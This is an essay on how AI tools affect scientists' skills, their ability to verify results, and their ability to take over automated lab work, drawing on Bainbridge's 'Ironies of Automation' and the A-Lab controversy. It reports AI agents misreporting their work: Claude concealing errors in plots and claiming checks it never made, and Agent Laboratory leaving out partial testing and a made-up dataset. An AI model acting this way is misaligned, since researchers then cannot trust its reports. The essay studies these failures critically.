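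Hogg's own field offers a counterexample. A European military contractor built and operated Gaia, a spacecraft that mapped the stars, and no research-active astronomers took part in that work. Astronomers received calibrated data, and Hogg thinks Gaia was probably the most productive space mission in astrophysics for its cost in the past decade. Because astronomers didn't run the instrument, the scientists who processed the data had to work out for themselves some of the spacecraft's rules for choosing what to send to Earth. But the contractor's engineers still had the skills to build and run the spacecraft. If a whole generation of scientists leaves data analysis to AI agents, there may be no other group of people who can still do it.

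### Trials with programmers and schoolchildren

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when an AI tool helps them. The 52 participants regularly programmed in Python, and most were professional or freelance developers. They had to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none had used before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

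According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

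The gap was widest on questions about diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but their explanation for it is plausible. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Some of the errors appeared only when a person had misunderstood how Trio works, so fixing them taught what the quiz tested. The more often an assistant writes correct code, the fewer of these errors its users would have to learn from.

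Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How participants used the AI assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
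| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The seven participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI, and took hardly any longer than those who had it write the code. But the groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those keen to understand Trio may have asked better questions and might have learned more with or without AI.

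*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with schoolchildren, held at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, in which they practised with their usual books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a guided tutor (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The tutor ran on the same kind of model as the chatbot, but teachers had contributed to its instructions and it gave hints instead of answers.

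KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Pupils with the guided tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly, but their test scores only matched those of pupils who had practised without AI. A teacher who judged these pupils by their practice work would have ranked them wrongly, and Bob's professor might make the same mistake.

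Later experiments have found different average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two of the larger ones. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 participants, found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The losses were concentrated among participants who requested solutions, and the gains among those who requested explanations. Shen and Tamkin's table shows the same pattern and has the same weakness, since participants chose which kind of help to request.

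Students may ask AI tools for answers more often outside experiments than in them. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on students who use an online mathematics program. The paper found changes only on problems that are easy to hand to an AI tool. These changes grew steadily over nearly three years and disappeared when someone was supervising. The researchers inferred AI use from this pattern because they could not see what else was on the students' screens.

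### How well these trials represent a doctorate

Programming is a large part of many doctorates, and students who analyse data often have to learn unfamiliar packages like Trio. InfoQ (2026) quotes Tom Smykowski, who objects that Shen and Tamkin measured how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That makes the trial more relevant to doctoral students, since most of their work is learning new things. The trial may also be relevant to their supervisors, because more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and at every level of experience those who worked without AI scored higher on average than those who used it. An established scientist who takes up a new method with an AI tool might never learn to check that method, even if she is good at her old ones.

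School mathematics is a weaker substitute for research, because teachers know the answer to each problem and could therefore help build a tutor that gave good hints. A supervisor might do the same for a student's first project if it resembled earlier work. Nobody could write hints in advance for the new kind of work that Hogg thinks makes someone an astrophysicist.

Both trials were also short. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, and their participants were working for a flat fee and had no particular need for Trio afterwards. A doctoral student has an interest in the subject, an examination to pass, and several years in which to notice and fill gaps in her understanding. Even in the short trial, some participants who used AI told the researchers that they had been "lazy" or still had such gaps. But over years of delegation the gaps could also accumulate, because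 a student who has not understood one method is less prepared to learn the next one that builds on it.

Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they studied, because agents leave people with even less to do. That is plausible, but the results in their table don't quite support it. The four people who handed everything over to the assistant scored 39%, more than the four who kept working with it on their errors, though with such small groups the order could easily be due to chance.

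### Learning less and learning too little

These experiments compare groups with each other, not with a standard, so they can show that people who used AI learned less but not that they learned too little to validate a result. Nobody measured how much a person needs to know to do that. If spotting a faulty program required a score of 40% on the Trio quiz, for example, the average participant in both groups could do it, and if it required 80%, the average participant in neither group could. AI would have made the difference for an average participant only if the required score lay between the two groups' averages.

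In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners missed far more of the silent defects than advanced programmers did, which suggests that a student who stayed a beginner would make a poor checker. The experiment does not show how much more skill a student would need. The skill required would rise if the tools' errors became subtler, at a time when students may be learning less, though it could fall if automatic checks improved.

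A student could also learn to check results without doing all the work by hand. Bainbridge thought that knowledge needs use and feedback. Working by hand provides both, because a wrong program often crashes or gives an absurd answer. A student who supervised an agent through ten projects in a year might see more kinds of failure than Alice saw in one, if someone told her which results were failures. Bob gets no such feedback, because the agent fixes its own bugs before he has to understand them and the professor sees only normal progress. He might have learned more if he had written down what he expected before each run, or had to find errors that the professor already knew about. The trials did not test such training.

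Without feedback, a student may also learn things that are wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on medicine, defines mis-skilling as acquiring a distorted skill by accepting a tool's errors, and credits the idea to Berzin and Topol. A student who learned from Claude's draft that Schwartz's formula looked as it should would be worse off than one who had never seen such a formula, because she would be confident that it was right.

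A study of doctoral students would need to compare them with a fixed standard as well as with each other. Researchers could give the students AI-written analyses from their own field, some sound and some with planted errors, and let them use their usual tools. The researchers would count the errors each student found and the sound results she rejected, and record which checks she came up with on her own. An oral examination on a student's own thesis would be a poor substitute, because she can prepare for questions about work she knows.

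Forbidding some students to use AI would probably fail. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings in the next pilot lowered the figure only to about 25%. It might be easier to vary when students get the tools. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests medical schools should perhaps restrict access until trainees have basic competence. Some departments could try the same with first-year students while others gave full access from the start, which would test Karamanis's belief that the order matters. The researchers would still have to record what students actually used, and whether they asked for answers or explanations.

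They would have to test everyone at the start as well, because AI may affect strong and weak students differently. Lehmann (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, observed that language models widened the gap between students with high and low prior knowledge. With a simple comparison, they would also need about 115 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one Shen and Tamkin found. Few departments admit that many, so several universities would have to take part and follow their students until those students were supervising work of their own.

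The researchers could set the standard by giving the same test to scientists who finished their doctorates shortly before these tools became common. Experienced professors would be a less useful comparison because they have had decades longer to learn. But these recent graduates gain experience every year, and many now use AI, so the researchers would have to test them soon.

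## Judging results without knowing the right answer

Even a scientist with perfect attention and excellent training would face the problem in Bainbridge's fifth premise. The owners of a plant put a computer in charge because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge its decisions. Scientists likewise use AI tools to get answers they could not have found themselves, or not as quickly, and then have to decide whether to believe them.

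### The monitor's standard

The operator cannot follow the computer in real time, so she can judge its decisions only against her own opinion, which the owners already consider worse than the computer's. Nobody learns much from her agreement, and if she disagrees, she is probably wrong.

However, a worse judge can still be useful if there is some other way to settle disagreements. Suppose an AI tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A scientist answers the same questions on her own and is right 80% of the time, both when the tool is right and when it is wrong. She will disagree with the tool 230 times, and the tool will be right in 190 of those cases, so overruling it each time would make the results worse. But if she can test the 230 disputed answers in some other way, she will find 40 of the tool's 50 errors with less than a quarter of the work of testing all 1,000 answers.

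The example assumes that she forms her opinion independently. If she sees the tool's answer first, she may anchor on it, as Endsley warned, and be less likely to disagree when she should. The example also assumes that another test exists and that she has time to use it. An operator in a running plant often has neither, and must choose between her own opinion and the computer's answer before the decision takes effect.

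Bainbridge came close to this solution when she discussed computers that guard against operators' mistakes. She recommended that the computers usually check an action's effects, because this requires no assumptions about the operator's strategy. People can check a computer's work in the same way. If they can see whether its answer works, they don't need to follow its reasoning or be able to match it.

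### Cheap, costly and missing tests

Testing an answer can be much easier than finding it. Cecilia Garraffo could not work out an exact description of her rotating black hole, but if an AI tool gave her a candidate formula, she could use ordinary algebra software to check whether it satisfied the theory's equations.

Other results are harder to test.

| What an AI tool claims | How to test it separately | Cost of the test |
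|---|---|---|
| This formula solves the equation | Put it into the equation | Low |
| This published paper supports the claim | Find the paper and read it | Low |
| This material will be stable | Make it and measure it | Months of work |
| This drug helps patients | Run a clinical trial | Years and a large budget |
| This pattern in the galaxies dates from the early universe | Observe a second universe | No such test |
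| This is why a species died out | Rerun history | No such test |

The fifth premise applies only weakly to the first two rows. It applies more strongly to the next two, because a scientist with a hundred candidate materials and the money to make ten must rely on the tool's output or her own judgment to choose which ten. AI tools may worsen the shortage of testing capacity, since they produce candidates far faster than laboratories can test them.

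For the cases in the last two rows, scientists can still test the method. A cosmologist can simulate galaxies in a universe whose history she has chosen, run the analysis on them, and see whether it recovers that history. She knows not to trust the analysis if it fails, but even if it succeeds, she has to assume that the real universe resembles her simulation in the ways that matter. Other kinds of evidence, such as fossils or old radiation, may make one explanation much more likely than another, but somebody has to judge how much weight that evidence deserves.

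### Faults and discoveries

A process operator has one advantage over the scientist, because the plant's owners have already decided what temperature and pressure they want. She can compare each reading with its target even if she cannot follow the computer's decisions. If a reading is off target, either the process or the instrument needs attention. A scientist who gets an unexpected reading also has to consider that the experiment and the instrument are fine and her expectation was wrong.

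In 1964 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found that their antenna in New Jersey picked up a faint hiss from every direction. They spent months looking for a fault, and even cleaned pigeon droppings out of the antenna, before they learned that the hiss was radiation left over from the early universe. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured particles called neutrinos that seemed to have travelled faster than light, but later found a badly connected optical cable in their timing system. Nobody could have told which of these results was a discovery from how surprising it was.

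An AI tool that treats every mismatch as an error would therefore discard discoveries. When Claude adjusted Schwartz's plots until they looked right, it hid errors, including the effects of a wrong formula, and it could have hidden a real effect in the same way. Reporting every mismatch as a discovery would be no better, because most surprising readings have ordinary causes.

Bainbridge considered having a computer calculate the correct values at each moment of a changing process and display them as targets for the plant operator. She thought this only raised the same problems in a different form. If the computer can generate the right values, it might as well do the monitoring, and the operator still can't tell whether the computer is working correctly. A scientist who compares a result with a computer's prediction is in a similar position, because the prediction may also be wrong.

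### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science have their own version of Bainbridge's problem. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know every element of it that matters to whether its result is justified, so a program may be opaque to the scientist who uses it but clear to the colleague who wrote it. He called a process essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all those elements. For example, no human can survey the billions of steps in a large simulation, however good the documentation.

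The control computer Bainbridge described was hard to follow mainly because it was fast. People had written its rules, so an engineer could have checked a record of its decisions later. Slowing down a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, would not help as much. A person could watch every multiplication and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another.

In 2023 the philosopher Eamon Duede replied that opaque tools can still contribute to sound science, relying on an old distinction between how scientists find an idea and how they justify it. A chemist can take a suggestion from a network, make the molecule and measure its properties. Her measurements justify the claim equally well wherever the idea came from.

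The reply is convincing if the test is separate from the tool. That can be hard to establish, as chemists found when an automated laboratory in California announced 41 new compounds.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*) reported that the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 of 58 "novel" compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The researchers had chosen the targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed material properties, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products.

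The measurement was powder X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal sit in repeating positions, and X-rays that strike them scatter strongly at certain angles. The instrument records a peak at each of these angles, and chemists use the pattern of peaks to identify the substance. If a sample contains several substances, their peaks all appear in the same pattern.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) has since been corrected, as described below, and the corrected version explains how software read the peaks. The researchers trained a neural network afresh for each target, using the patterns of known compounds containing the same elements, plus a pattern for the target. The A-Lab had no measured pattern for the target, so they calculated one from the predicted structure. They simulated 200 versions of each pattern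 to imitate the imperfections of real samples.

The researchers then ran the network 100 times on each measurement, randomly removing half its connections each time, and accepted the most frequent answer. The share of runs that gave this answer served as the software's confidence. High confidence was only weak evidence that the answer was right, because all 100 versions had learned from the same patterns and could make the same mistake. The software also could not identify a compound that nobody had predicted, because it could name only the target and the compounds in its training set.

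A second program checked the network's answer by Rietveld refinement, a standard method in which chemists calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure's details to best match the measurement. If the target made up less than half the sample, the A-Lab tried other recipes.

This test used the same X-ray measurement as the network and started from the network's answer, so it only resembles the separate test that Duede's argument calls for. It could show that the target was compatible with the peaks, but to show that the A-Lab had made the target, somebody also had to rule out the known compounds that might produce similar peaks.

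### The reanalysis

Chemists raised objections soon after publication. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 compounds for which the A-Lab's team had claimed some success and concluded that none was new. The 43 were the original 41 plus two that people had obtained by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's samples.

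Much of their case concerns how atoms are ordered in crystals. Two metals in a crystal can occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement, or they can share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because the usual calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a point. Its list of unmade compounds therefore includes ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists have known for years. A laboratory that aims for the ordered version and gets the disordered one has made a compound that was already known.

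Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in the 36 compounds that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes. The team counted the other seven as partial successes because the target made up less than half the sample.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matched the measurement very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
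| Nothing showed that the metals were ordered, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

Of the 36 compounds, 35 had at least one error, and some had several. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of 58 compounds as predicted, a success rate of 5%, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

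To catch such an error in Mg3NiO4, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, a chemist had to know which peak to look for. If the two metals were ordered as predicted, the pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, and the rest of it fits a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years.

In another case, the A-Lab's scans could not have shown whether its MgV4Cu3O14 was ordered or disordered, because the two versions differ mainly in a peak at 9.3 degrees and the scans started at 10. For a compound of lead, tin and antimony, even a perfect scan would hardly distinguish the predicted version from the disordered one that chemists described in the 1980s, because their patterns are almost identical.

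Leeman and colleagues also explain why a better score for the fit would not have solved the problem. The score adds up the differences between the calculated and measured patterns. A missing peak, which may disprove the whole claim, may add no more to the score than slightly wrong shapes in the other peaks, which may hardly matter. A person looking at the graph can treat these errors differently because she knows what the researchers are trying to show. Even an excellent fit is not enough if a known compound fits equally well.

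Their own reanalysis is limited because they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, which gave them poorer data than the originals. They do not claim that their alternative identifications are final. Showing that known compounds could explain a pattern undermines a claim of discovery, but it does not establish what was in every sample.

### The reply and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab's team conceded that the system did not match human standards, but maintained that it could quickly prove that a substance can be made, after which chemists could study it in detail. The team also said that the materials were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues countered that the measurements did not prove that the A-Lab had made the materials, and that calling them "novel" in the A-Lab paper's title was highly misleading if they were new only to the software.

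*Nature* published a correction in 2026, more than two years after the original article. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say in *Author Correction* that they meant the materials were new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They went through the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound because they had included it in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, and the article now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%.

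These are not the same 36 compounds as in the critics' table, which includes Zn2Cr3FeO8, the compound the team later removed.

The team's explanation of "novel" is hard to reconcile with the original article. The article described the targets as new to the laboratory, but it also said that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports "to the best of our knowledge", which is a claim about science as a whole. The corrected article no longer has "novel" in its title and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets, but the copy in the PubMed Central archive still has a summary line announcing 41 novel compounds.

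The claim of novelty has gone, but the two groups still disagree about how often the A-Lab made its target material. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this, because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties and so makes it a different material. Much of the gap between 36 successes and three comes from this difference in definition, and the rest comes from how the two groups read the same peaks.

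An important improvement in the corrected analysis is that, for each claimed success, the team checked whether any known compound could account for the peaks, and found that only a fit including the target was satisfactory. But the team was still checking its own work with the same kind of evidence. To settle the remaining cases, chemists would need other measurements, such as the composition of each substance in the sample or X-ray diffraction from a single crystal. Single-crystal diffraction gives more reliable structures, but it requires growing a crystal first.

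### Where the A-Lab's check failed

Bainbridge's argument explains part of the case. The A-Lab's software looked for a match with a calculated pattern, which served as something like a target value. But a computer had produced that pattern using a method that leaves out disorder, so a match could not reveal any disorder the method had missed.

The fifth premise does not fully explain the case, because the A-Lab's critics did better than its software although they could not synthesise compounds as fast or follow the neural network's reasoning. They needed the measurements, a list of known compounds and enough chemistry to think of the alternatives. This supports Duede's view that an opaque tool need not prevent people from judging its results, and here the lack of a separate test mattered more than the opacity.

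People also share some of the blame with the software. When the automatic fit was poor, they analysed the pattern by hand, and when they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered structure. As a result, they assigned some compounds a different structure from the predicted one. People also wrote the claim of novelty, and the journal's reviewers let it through, so only outside critics challenged it.

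The project that Da Silva and colleagues present as a successful contrast to the A-Lab is almost certainly the A-Lab itself. They cite it under the exact original title of the A-Lab article but name a different journal. They also cite the reanalysis as a 2023 preprint by Palgrave and Schoop with "Reanalysis" in its title, but the critics posted their preprint in January 2024 under the title *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*. Anyone can find these discrepancies by looking up the titles, which is one of the easy tests in the table above.

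Disorder has remained a problem since the dispute. In the seminar abstract *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) warns that prediction tools still often present known disordered materials as new ordered ones. He discusses TaCr2O6, a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen predicted and that chemists then made in a disordered form.

### Flaws outside the finished paper

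The A-Lab's critics could work from published graphs because the graphs contained much of the evidence. But sometimes the flaw lies in a choice that the paper doesn't report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such flaws in two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that required the agents to develop a program that sorts strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The task was new, so the agents could not have seen the answers in their training data.

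In one experiment, the researchers had a target value to check results against, which ordinary research lacks. To find out whether the agents cheated by looking at the test data, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest cheating.

They found no cheating of this kind, but they did find that Agent Laboratory left problems with its data out of its papers. In one run, it reported 71% where the ceiling was 70%, without disclosing that it had tested its program on only part of the data. In another run, it made up its own dataset and did not disclose that either. That run scored 66%, so checking the score against the ceiling would have raised no suspicion, even though a plausible result can be just as unsound as an impossible one.

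The agents also made arbitrary choices. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate its method, it chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a selection. The researchers had shuffled the list each time, so a dataset's position had nothing to do with its merits. The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, took 18% of its choices from the easiest group, and 47% when the list included the best previous score on each dataset. A reader who sees only the four chosen datasets in a paper cannot tell how the agent picked them.

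The most serious flaw was in how the agents chose which experiments to report. Researchers are supposed to choose a method using one set of data and then test it once on another. If they try many methods on the test data and report the best one, its score will be partly luck. Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection mechanism five candidate studies, then swapped the test scores so that the study with the best results in development had the worst test score. Both mechanisms systematically favoured studies with high test scores, even when their other results were weak, and the finished paper would show only the selected study.

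Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether studies contained such flaws. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve if half the studies were flawed. When it also had the agents' logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Queen and colleagues had earlier found a similar result, with AI auditors doing far better when they had the full research record. But neither test shows how much the logs would help scientists.

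Besides getting better access to the process, scientists could catch biased selection by running the winning method on fresh data and checking whether its score fell. This would be easy with coloured shapes, because Luo and colleagues can generate as many as they like, but impossible for a study that had already used every known patient with a rare disease. Records of the process matter most when the result can't be tested again, because the logs might be the only evidence that the agent had tried 50 methods and reported one.

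### Bainbridge's remedy and its cost

Bainbridge proposed that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods, criteria and a pace that they can follow. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find where the disagreement began. Bainbridge accepted that the computer might then have to use a less efficient method.

Plant operators have to keep up with the process as it runs. A scientist can usually let the tool work quickly and read the record later, but the reading still takes time. The A-Lab tested 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. If a chemist needed half a day to analyse each result properly (a guess for illustration), checking them all would take about 178 working days. Leeman and colleagues warn, without giving figures, that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have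 to do the analysis.

She could save most of that time by checking only the results she meant to publish. Checking 41 compounds would take about 21 working days and would have delayed the A-Lab's announcement by a month, which seems a short delay compared with a dispute that lasted more than two years. However, she would miss errors in the other results. The A-Lab used each analysis to choose its next recipe, so a misread sample could have led it to try the wrong recipes or give up on a target it had already made.

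Restricting a tool to methods that people can follow could slow research and leave some problems unsolved, because they may have no good solution that a person could follow. The restriction also brings little benefit where an easy test exists, since a scientist can judge the answer without knowing where it came from. Familiar methods don't guarantee a correct result either. Chemists understand Rietveld refinement well, but the A-Lab's team still drew the wrong conclusion about novelty from it.

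The criteria may be the most useful to a scientist, and the easiest to provide, of the things Bainbridge wanted the operator to be able to follow. The A-Lab could have kept its neural network and still listed the known compounds it considered, with a graph of how well each one fitted. A chemist could then have disagreed with a particular comparison or named a compound missing from the list. Leeman and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone who claims a new material should say how it is new and test whether a known one would explain the data.

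The scientist also needs to see evidence that the tool has not interpreted. Bainbridge mentioned an "ironic but sensible suggestion" that a plant's most important readings should reach the operator by direct wire, with computer displays only for the finer detail. A laboratory can do the equivalent by publishing raw measurements in a reusable form, so that critics don't have to reconstruct them from graphs, as the A-Lab's did. An agent's log should likewise come from the software that carried out each step and not from the agent's own account, since Claude told Schwartz that it had verified things it had never checked.

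## Time pressure and taking over the work

An operator who has been running a plant all morning knows more than the dials show. If a tank is at 80 degrees, she knows it is still warming because she opened a steam valve ten minutes ago, and that she will have to turn the valve down at 85 degrees. A colleague who has just walked in can see only the current temperature. The operator's expectations and plans make up the working picture in Bainbridge's fourth premise.

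An operator who takes over from a failed automatic system does not get the half hour that manual operators took before a shift to build this picture of the process. She can read the dials, but she cannot tell whether a reading of 80 degrees is normal for this stage or the first sign of the fault, and she may have to move a valve before she finds out. Bainbridge also cites a comment by Ephrath and Young that people need time just to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

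### Stopping or stabilising

Most research does not require anyone to take over work under time pressure. Schwartz could have left Claude's draft alone for a month and found it unchanged. Bainbridge's first remedy for an operator who lacks a working picture of the process was to have the plant shut itself down where that is simple and inexpensive, as stopping is for most research. Her other remedies are for processes that someone has to keep steady, such as an aircraft in flight, and they depend on how fast things go wrong.

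| Situation | Bainbridge's remedy | Possible case in research |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Automatic shutdown | An agent analysing stored data |
| The process can wait several minutes | A person works out what is happening, then shuts it down | A robot stuck while holding a stable sample |
| Someone has to act sooner | Well-practised responses that buy time | A solvent spill near a heater |
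| The failure takes seconds | A reliable automatic response, or no plant at all if a failure would cost too much | A reaction that overheats and explodes |

Bainbridge ended "Ironies of Automation" by observing that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Her evidence was the ingenuity of the researchers whose proposals for human-computer collaboration she had just reviewed.

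A recent chemistry project also suggests that unhurried people can do well. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, cite a search for a better catalyst in which people spent 34.7 hours thinking about 160 experiments, about 13 minutes on each. A language model needed about an hour in total and got through experiments twice as fast. But it made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and the people found a catalyst that was on average more active than those from two runs by the model. The people were experts in the field, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra time made the difference.

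### Faults in self-driving laboratories

Laboratories where robots handle chemicals are the clearest exception, although stopping works for some of their faults too. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a collection of test cases for robots, includes one in which a robot has to unload an autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment with pressurised steam. The door will not open, and a red light shows that it is locked. The robot presses the release button and then turns the manual override key, but neither works. The correct response is to stop trying, leave the machine in standby and ask a technician to unlock it.

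The technician did not see what the robot did, but she has time to think and can read its log first. She would need to know that it had already turned the override key, or she might misread the state of the lock. When the second mate of the *Crown Princess* took the wheel, he also did not know what settings the others had chosen, but he had to steer at once.

A dropped vial can be more urgent. *PREVENT* (2025) warns that the sensors robots use to navigate a laboratory do not detect spilt liquid or objects as small as a vial, so a robot may drop a sample and carry on. If nobody deals with the spill, it can expose people to toxic chemicals or start a fire. *LabRobFail* (2026), a classification of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, has four levels of severity, two of which include failures that need a person to intervene.

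In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested a way for people to intervene from a distance. They staged three faults: a robot that stopped halfway through moving a vial, a missing vial holder, and a vial that had fallen over after the robot dropped it. Volunteers steered the robot's arm with a three-dimensional mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. They tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled some of the arm's rotations than when one knob controlled everything, though the study was small and exploratory.

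These tasks tested how well people could steer the arm. A chemist who took over in a real laboratory would also need to know what was in the vial, how long it had been lying there and whether the sample was still usable. The wrist camera could show her where the vial was, but she would have to get the rest from the laboratory's records.

Stopping the robot may not stop the reaction. Some reactions give off heat, which makes them go faster and give off more heat, and a flask in this state keeps getting hotter after the robot has stopped. Somebody or something has to cool it, and a scientist who gets an alert at home will probably be too late. This case belongs in the last row of the table, where Bainbridge did not want to rely on a person at all.

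Software can block some dangerous experiments before they start. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that simulates each run first and rejects chemical combinations that could react dangerously. This means nobody has to take over, but only for hazards that someone has written into VERID's rules.

### Deadlines outside the laboratory

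When instrument time is short, stopping work can mean losing data even when nothing is dangerous. If a team has three nights on a large telescope and its software starts pointing at the wrong stars on the second, every hour spent finding out why is an hour of lost observations. An astronomer may do better to follow Bainbridge's advice to buy time, pointing the telescope by hand and investigating later. The astronomer can do that only if she knows which targets the software had finished.

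In medicine and public health, waiting to act also has consequences for patients. In May 2020 the World Health Organization paused a trial of hydroxychloroquine, a possible treatment for Covid-19, within days of a study in *The Lancet* that linked the drug to more deaths. Less than two weeks after publication, three of the study's four authors retracted it because they could not get an independent audit of the data. The WHO had to decide before anyone could check the study properly. Patients might lose a useful drug if it paused the trial, or keep receiving a harmful one if it did not. A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI tool's suggested treatment for a very sick patient faces the same problem, often with only minutes to decide, so Bainbridge's premise applies to her almost unchanged.

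Competition to publish first also creates a deadline, but a scientist can choose to miss it, unlike the pilot of a damaged aircraft. She may lose a job or a prize by waiting, but her result does not become less correct while she checks it, and if a rival publishes first, science still gets the result. Journals and employers could also reduce this pressure by giving credit to both teams, whereas a policy change cannot give anyone more time in a physical emergency.

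### What a pause does not restore

An operator who gets her half hour can learn most of what she needs by watching the plant. The tank's future behavior depends mainly on its current temperature, pressure and contents, which she can measure. Its history matters less because the readings already reflect it.

A scientist cannot learn what she needs from the present state of an analysis in the same way. The same graph could come from the right data or last year's version, and from a sample of 20 or 2,000. To know whether the graph is sound and how to repair it, she has to know how the agent made it. Even with unlimited time, she cannot get this working picture by looking at the result alone.

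Before changing anything, she has to find out which version of the data the agent used, what it removed, and what it tried and abandoned. It may have dropped a good method only because the computer ran out of memory, or it may already have tried the repair she has in mind. The agent's unstated assumptions are the hardest to find, because she does not know what to search for. Mitchell and colleagues add that someone who oversees an agent while it works has to keep its goals, present state and earlier actions in mind at once, and that current interfaces are not designed to support this.

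Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents almost every day. All of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples when it should have had 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found an error in how it had carried it out. A third had an experiment ruined by one wrong condition in the code, and noticed only because knowing the field well made the result look suspicious.

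A fault in one of Óptima's experiments shows how information can be split among people and programs. Óptima is an AI agent that plans experiments for laboratory robots. In this experiment, a robot mixed ethanol with a detergent and photographed droplets of the mixture to measure their contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a droplet meets the surface under it. The target was 65 degrees.

One of Óptima's AI subagents had written the program that ran the search, which recorded an angle of 180 degrees whenever an experiment returned no measurement. The search software treated this as a terrible result. The program first suggested a mixture that needed more ethanol than the robot could supply, and after that failure the next eight suggestions all contained far less ethanol than the level that later proved promising. Then two mixtures close to the best so far also got 180 degrees, because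 a light behind the droplets had shifted slightly and the software could not detect their edges.

The experimentalist traced the failed measurements to the light, but nobody told Óptima. When Óptima reviewed the results, it recognised that the program should have treated the failures as missing data. Someone who took over with only the list of angles would not have known what caused the failures or how they had affected the search, and might have concluded that the best mixtures were the worst.

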